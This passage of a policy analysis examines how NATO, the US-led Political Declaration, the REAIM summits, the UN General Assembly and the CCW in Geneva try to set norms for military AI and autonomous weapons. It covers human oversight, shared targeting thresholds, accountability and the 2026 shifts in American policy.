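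The United States took a similar approach with a wider group of countries in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it proposed in February 2023 and revised that November. Its ten measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing, and training that helps operators resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. None of them requires a person to approve each strike. Each endorsing state promises to publish whatever information it considers "appropriate" about how it has carried out the measures.

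By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsers. That month, delegates from 46 of them and 14 observer countries met near Washington and set up three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain would lead the group on testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal the one on training and documentation, and Austria the one on legal review and oversight. The full group planned to meet again in 2025. By February 2026, however, Horowitz and Kahn were suggesting in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that another forum absorb the training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration, which implies that this work had lapsed.

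Two smaller groups focus on practical cooperation. The Pentagon started the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 with twelve other countries, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, so that officials could compare their methods. AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, runs joint trials. In April 2023 its members flew drones together in England, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. A country that runs an ally's model needs to know what pictures the ally trained it on and how it failed in tests, so such trials create demand for common standards even without a declaration.

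| Agreement | Members | Commitment | Follow-up | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles and strategy | 32 allies | Six principles covering a system's whole life | Review board, toolkits, self-assessment by NATO bodies | Active |
| Political Declaration | 54 states by March 2024 | Ten measures | Working groups, and whatever each state chooses to publish | Apparently dormant |
| AI Partnership for Defense | 16 countries by 2021 | Exchange of methods, with no binding rules | Meetings of officials | Unclear |
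| AUKUS work on AI | Australia, Britain, United States | Joint development | Trials | Little public information |

### How American policy has changed

The allied principles came largely from the United States. In February 2020, during President Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, each of which has a close counterpart on NATO's list. In October 2024, the Biden administration added a framework for national security agencies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, the framework prohibited a few uses and required agencies to assess risks before deploying other sensitive systems.

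The second Trump administration has put speed first. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls an "AI-first" agenda. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the main strategy leaves out ethical use. The strategy has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, which leaves the law as the only limit on how the armed forces may use them.

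Allies have different legal obligations. Most European NATO members have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets detailed rules for protecting civilians. The United States has not, although it accepts some of those rules as customary law. A use of AI that an American lawyer approves may therefore be unlawful for a Belgian officer on the same network.

The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Defense One warns that commanders may now interpret that older standard differently or ignore it. Military priorities had changed more than the formal rule. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).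 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Some members of Congress want to define "human judgment" more precisely. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way for operators to stop them, a fallback to manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according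 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that Washington has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. This fairly describes the administration's priorities but is too strong for American policy as a whole, because the directive still stands and a Republican-led committee voted to make it stricter.

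### From a principle to an off switch

Officials have to make a series of smaller decisions before a principle such as governability has any effect. For example, if a NATO member buys an anti-drone gun whose software can choose its own targets, the principle might require rules like those below.

| Stage | What officials have to settle | A rule they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which weapons need special approval, and from whom | A named senior official approves any weapon that can select targets |
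| Procurement | What the manufacturer must build | The operator can stop the gun within one second, and it stops by itself if it loses contact |
| Testing | What counts as proof | Testers jam the radio link and show the camera decoys |
| Rules of engagement | When the gun may fire without approval | Only at small uncrewed aircraft, inside a marked zone |
| Training | Whether crews will really use the controls | Crews practise with software that is sometimes wrong |

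A failure at one stage can undo good work at the others. An off switch that passed every test is of little use if the crew has never seen the software make a mistake and so sees no reason to press it. Contracts matter most for small countries, which usually buy finished systems. If the manufacturer did not build a gun to stop when it loses contact, the buyer cannot add that feature through its rules of engagement.

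Human responsibility depends on staffing as well as software. If a targeting program proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the officer can check only 12 an hour. The army then has to employ five officers, slow the program down, or accept that nobody has examined most of the targets. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may already be moving faster than humans can check (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

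Officers also need to know how a court or an inquiry would judge them. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard applies to a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on a recommendation written by AI. An officer who doesn't know the standard might approve every recommendation for fear of being too slow, or refuse every one for fear of prosecution.

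NATO can reduce some of this work. Its testing range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first campaign in March 2026, and allies that trust its results need not repeat every test. They will have limited time for testing, because NATO wants its members to bring new technology into service within 24 months.

### One targeting chain, two rules

The hardest disagreements appear when allies connect their weapons. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes one ally that requires a person to authorise every engagement, another that lets software fire inside an approved area, and a third that treats the same action as routine self-defence. Their equipment exchanges data perfectly, but they share no rule for when it may fire.

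Coalitions used to rely on people to handle such differences. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* explains that technical standards never had to include the authority to fire, because an officer made that decision under a national chain of command. In air campaigns, many governments also appointed a "red card holder", an officer who could keep their country's aircraft out of a particular strike. This works when planners have hours to consider a target, but not when linked systems find and attack one in seconds.

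No NATO principle specifies which country's threshold applies in a shared system. The country that owns the weapon has the strongest claim, since its forces must obey its own rules whatever its partners prefer. But if only the owner's threshold counts, a more cautious ally's radar may guide a strike that the ally's own rules forbid. Oktenli therefore proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form and that the shared system apply the most restrictive one by default.

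When allies' rules differ, following the stricter set is a sensible default, but the rules often restrict different things, so neither set is stricter overall. One country might require human approval but allow strikes in towns, while another lets software fire without approval but only at sea. A system that followed both sets would fire only at sea and only with human approval. In general, a system should act only when it meets the conditions of every country contributing to the strike.

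Requiring human approval for each shot can also endanger the people the system is meant to protect. Suppose that ten attack drones approach an allied base at 50 metres a second and the radar detects them 3 kilometres away, which gives the defenders 60 seconds. An officer who needs 15 seconds to approve each shot can approve four, so six drones get through. Under the permissive ally's rule, the software could engage all ten. This matters to NATO, whose members announced in July 2026 that they would invest more than $40 billion in defences against drones over five years.

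The allies could settle this case in advance, for instance by letting one approval cover attacks on a group of uncrewed aircraft inside a marked zone. They could still require separate approval for each attack on people or vehicles, where a mistake is worse and there is usually more time. An ally that could not accept group approval would disconnect its sensors when the others switched to it, so the others would need to practise fighting without those sensors.

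Sharing thresholds is also risky. Global Security Review warns that visibly different national rules show an enemy where an alliance will hesitate. An enemy that knew the Dutch rules required approval and the American ones did not could send its drones past the Dutch battery. Allies can keep the exact settings secret from outsiders, but they have to share them with each other, and each additional country that holds them makes a leak more likely.

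Oktenli identifies three parties that could be held accountable: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors and data pointed to the target, and the commander who configured the network. Under international law, several states can be responsible for the same unlawful act, so accountability need not fall on only one of the three. The state that fired is responsible for the actions of its own forces. The state that supplied the data may share responsibility if it knew that its partner was acting unlawfully. The commander may face discipline or prosecution at home.

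The bigger difficulty is proof, because investigators would need to know which threshold the system applied, what the sensors showed, which software version was running and whether anybody approved the shot. Oktenli's proposal includes a log of the threshold, and the Senate committee's draft would require American systems to record how they chose a target. But an American log might contain secrets that Washington would not show to a Dutch inquiry. Allies should agree on access to these records before they connect their systems, since a government under investigation has little reason to share them afterwards.

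### How far national policies have converged

Allied governments now use much of the same language about military AI. Both NATO's principles and the Political Declaration call for "explicit, well-defined" uses, testing throughout a system's life, and a way to disengage or deactivate the system. The shared wording makes contracts and test reports easier to compare, but it is weak evidence that allies act alike, since most of it came from the same American source.

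Allies also differ less over human control than it first appears. Oktenli contrasts the flexible American directive with Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control. That coalition left office in 2025, and a weapon that needs no approval for each shot may still be under human control in other ways. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that in August 2025 eleven European members of NATO, including Germany and France, submitted a joint paper to United Nations talks arguing that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context. Their position is fairly close to the American phrase "appropriate levels".

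Allies disagree more sharply over whether existing law requires human control and judgment. Bruun and colleagues report that American diplomats deny that it does, though they consider both useful guidance for obeying the law. In December 2025 the United States also voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting a similar one the year before. Allies also define these weapons differently. Japan prefers a definition limited to systems that identify, select and engage targets, while Britain thinks that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

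Nobody checks whether allies keep their promises. The review board relies on self-assessment inside NATO and voluntary take-up outside it, so an ally could ignore the principles for years without other governments necessarily noticing. Adoption of military AI is also uneven across Europe, according to the International Centre for Defence and Security. A country that has bought few such systems has had little chance to test whether its policy works.

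Europe's dependence on American technology makes divergence harder to correct. The International Centre for Defence and Security writes that European governments had assumed AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would keep following the agreed principles. If American manufacturers now design for a customer that values speed and asks only for lawful use, European buyers may have to pay extra for approval screens and detailed logs, or do without them. They may also lose access to the technology, as the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models showed. Large joint orders would give them more influence over the design than separate national ones.

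### Is vague wording a strength?

Defenders of loose wording argue that without it there would be no agreement. NATO's 32 members have different laws, enemies and armies, and a rule requiring approval for every shot would have driven away those that already use automatic missile defences. The history of the Political Declaration also supports this argument. The American draft of February 2023 included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version dropped it, and dozens of states endorsed that version. Nobody can show that the deletion persuaded them to endorse it, but it removed one reason to refuse. Officials whose states have signed an agreement also keep meeting, and can make the rules more exact as they learn. When the signatories met in 2024, a Pentagon official said the aim was to help states meet the standards without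 imposing American ones on them.

Critics reply that allies have agreed only on words. CIGI notes that the main complaint about the Political Declaration is its failure to define "responsible AI". If a government signs only for show, its partners may plan operations believing that they share a rule, then discover the difference during a war, when it would do the most harm. The Pentagon's change of course in 2026 supports this criticism, because Washington could reverse its priorities without breaking any clear commitment to its allies.

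Each argument is right about a different kind of agreement. Vague principles do little harm in a declaration by 54 states, most of which will never connect their weapons to one another's. They are dangerous in a shared air-defence network, because engineers have to program whether the software waits for approval and for how long, and a word like "appropriate" does not specify either. If governments have not made those choices together, a contractor or the largest ally will make them. The few countries that join such a network should therefore write the settings, the exceptions and the right to see the logs into the agreement that governs it, even if the wider alliance never goes beyond its six principles.

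## How allies try to win wider support for their norms

A norm for military AI is much more useful if armies outside the alliance follow it too. Allied governments usually try to spread a norm in three steps. A few governments first agree on a text, then invite others to endorse it, and finally take its main ideas to the United Nations, where every state has a vote. NATO's principles cover only the first step, and the American-led Political Declaration stopped at the second.

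In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At a REAIM summit, the host prepares a document and governments decide whether to endorse it. A government that declines cannot stop others from endorsing it. This lets willing states move quickly, though the document has no legal force.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares support for the three summit documents. The latest figure for A Coruña comes from the list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

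| Summit | Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026, Reuters). Governments often sign such texts late, so the later figure of 45 is fairer to compare with Seoul's, but even by that count support fell by at least a quarter. Norms rarely reach a tipping point with the support of less than a third of all states. The Seoul document came close to that level, while the A Coruña document has the support of less than a quarter.

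The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. Its endorsers affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training. They also agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

Waldersee's report includes no official reason from either Washington or Beijing. The American decision fits the Trump administration's general opposition to international rules on AI. China's decision is harder to explain, since it had endorsed the first document but not the second. Chinese diplomats want the United Nations to have a larger role, so Beijing may prefer a forum where it can propose its own texts.

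Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the coming years, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, along with disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of big technology companies. A country that depends on both the United States and Europe could avoid offending either by not signing.

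The wording may also have reduced support. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. If he meant the term strictly, a declaration alone will not solve the problem.

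The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on it, and all four gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty. They may not want new limits, even voluntary ones, while they prepare for a possible war with Russia. But Finland gave the same notice and still endorsed the A Coruña document, so bordering Russia can't fully explain why the other four are absent.

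### Taking the text to the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and an updated version in 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegation recognised that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. RSIS therefore sees the resolutions as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries, not as a rival process.

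The Assembly voted on this and two related texts in December 2025, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 |

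The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed the resolution on military AI, whose main practical result was three days of talks. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said this one risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

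Those talks took place in Geneva in June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals that ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. REAIM's sponsors had won 167 votes, but only for a discussion, and participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful.

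The allies split differently on the nuclear vote. Britain and France had endorsed the A Coruña document, but they joined Russia and the United States in opposing the Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command systems. Every other nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. Britain and France had both pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected to the resolution's other content or to the Assembly setting terms for their arsenals. The A Coruña document also omits an expert commission's recommendation for a binding agreement on human control, which RSIS attributes to the nuclear powers' dislike of conditions.

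### One word in Geneva

States that want binding rules have mostly used another forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It has 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Since 2024 an expert group with a Dutch chair has drafted possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November the parties met for their Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do next. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument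 with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

A treaty had wide support. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states halfway through the conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates that support, because the count includes states that were merely open to negotiating an instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist.

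The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how treaty supporters gave up one phrase after another to keep both countries on board.

| Time | Main proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
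| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, around 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

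The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to accept "negotiations" of any kind. According to Løvold, other delegates suspected this was a tactic. Either way, under the consensus rule, one delegation's instructions outweighed the preferences of 98 governments.

The expert group now has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni said the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

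The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because the experts now have to produce the instrument itself rather than "a set of elements of an instrument". But both mandates require consensus and leave the instrument's legal status open. Russia or the United States could block the text while the experts are writing it, and again when the parties decide whether to make it binding.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must pursue them elsewhere. They could negotiate a separate treaty, as opponents of landmines did, or work through the General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Bruun and colleagues note that discussions of autonomous weapons had already expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. Either route would remove the Russian and American vetoes, but Russia and the United States could still refuse to join.

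### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Some allied governments are also seeking support for broader texts on AI security. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accept no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Including companies makes sense because they run the models and usually learn of an incident first. But only six governments support the Paris Call, far fewer than support any REAIM document.

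Britain wants to start with a larger group. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. He plans to seek agreement on it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so an agreement there would cover most of the countries that matter. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain may have to make the same kind of concessions as the treaty supporters in Geneva.

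### Breadth, precision and the great powers

More demanding proposals for rules on autonomous weapons get less support. The General Assembly figure below is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the last is from Løvold.

| Proposal in 2026 | Governments in favour |
|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 |
| A binding instrument, at least in principle | 98 |
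| The experts' draft elements as a basis for negotiations | More than 70 |
| A binding protocol within one year | About 12 |

The counts are not perfectly comparable, because different groups compiled them and a government that stayed silent on a proposal may still have liked it. But general resolutions clearly get more support than draft treaties. A government gives up almost nothing by voting for a general resolution, but to accept a draft treaty it has to check whether its own weapons would be legal.

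The precision of the texts explains the American position less well. The United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024 and a year later opposed a resolution that mainly arranged a meeting. American policy had changed far more than the texts had, so the United States probably would not have signed even a vaguer document at A Coruña. A vaguer document might have kept the support of some of the smaller states that had endorsed the Seoul blueprint.

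China fits the usual trade-off better, since it endorsed the first REAIM document, which was the most general, but neither of the later ones. It also abstained on the autonomous-weapons resolution in 2025, although it did not oppose the one on military AI. Vaguer wording might win back China's support, but such a general promise might not change what its armed forces do.

The absence of the great powers matters more for some purposes than for others. An agreement that neither the United States nor China has joined does very little to prevent an accidental clash between their drones. But common rules for testing and training can still help the 24 NATO members on the Spanish list work together, and can give an army buying its first AI system a standard to put in the contract. These states also have less reason to soften their text to suit the United States while it is unlikely to sign.

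RSIS suggests that REAIM should stop producing outcome documents and instead help states put safeguards into practice. In February, it was unclear whether there would be a fourth summit. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office already have one practical project, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI. They launched it at A Coruña with collaborators including people from Microsoft and Hitachi America, according to UNIDIR (2026). Such guidelines can influence design even where governments disagree, because manufacturers sell the same products to several armies.

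### Objections from outside the alliances

States outside the Western alliances disagree with each other about these norms, and some want stricter ones. Brazil and Mexico helped lead the campaign for a binding protocol in Geneva but do not appear on the Spanish list of REAIM endorsers. A state missing from the list may therefore still support limits on military AI.

Other governments object mainly to restrictions on technology. Since 2021, China has repeatedly proposed a General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly adopted it for the fourth time in December 2026. Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the vote and condemned the "abuse" of export controls and attempts to build a "technology iron curtain". He also said the technology gap between rich and poor countries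 was widening. At an earlier stage, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the resolution defended developing countries' right to use technology peacefully, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026).

Russia makes a similar argument about civilian AI. A Russian diplomat said that AI should not become a monopoly of selected states or companies, according to Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported.

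Allied norms can strengthen this complaint. Countries with the best AI chips restrict their sale, and many of them, or their close partners, then write the rules for using military AI. A poorer state may have to accept limits on systems it has not yet built, while the leaders have already used theirs in war. American forces, for example, used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in Iran in early 2026. On this view, export controls keep other states behind the leaders, and norms then make the resulting order look fair.

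The Non-Proliferation Treaty provoked a similar objection, because it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and required the other members to go without. India still refuses to join and calls the treaty discriminatory. But the treaty did recognise its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology in return, whereas a country that endorses a REAIM document gets no easier access to chips or models.

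The complaint is convincing about export controls. The Diffusion Rule, for example, would have limited India's purchases of AI chips without accusing it of any misuse. The complaint is weaker about norms. If norms mainly protected the American lead, the United States would presumably support them, yet it has opposed even talks on military AI. A rule requiring human approval would also restrict rich armies with fast automated weapons more than poor armies that have none. Testing requirements are a better example of unequal treatment, because a small army may lack a test range or specialists.

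China also has a strong interest in the complaint, because it is the main target of American chip controls. Its own draft rules would ban or restrict exports of some AI technologies. This suggests that Beijing objects more to controls aimed at China than to export controls in general, though developing countries' concerns about access are still real.

Many governments seem to accept both the norms and the complaint, judging by their votes. According to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), China's resolution first passed with 78 votes in favour, 53 against and 32 abstentions. The 2025 resolution on military AI received 167 votes in favour. The United Nations has 193 members, so at least 52 (167 + 78 − 193) must have voted for both, though four years apart. Pakistan co-sponsored China's resolution in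 2024, according to the United Nations. It also endorsed the A Coruña document and told the CCW conference in Geneva that the decision on autonomous weapons would make or break the convention's credibility.

Governments like Pakistan's are probably the easiest for the allies to win over, because they already accept limits on military AI and want better access to technology. Kenya hosted REAIM's African consultations in 2024 and 2025 and later endorsed the A Coruña document, but only three other African states are on Spain's list of endorsers. The document leaves out the expert commission's proposal for a network to share knowledge and help states build their skills. RSIS thinks governments were wary of the cost of new international bodies. The network would give poorer armies a practical reason to take part, especially if it included help with testing. China is already promising easier technology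 exports to members of its World AI Cooperation Organization.
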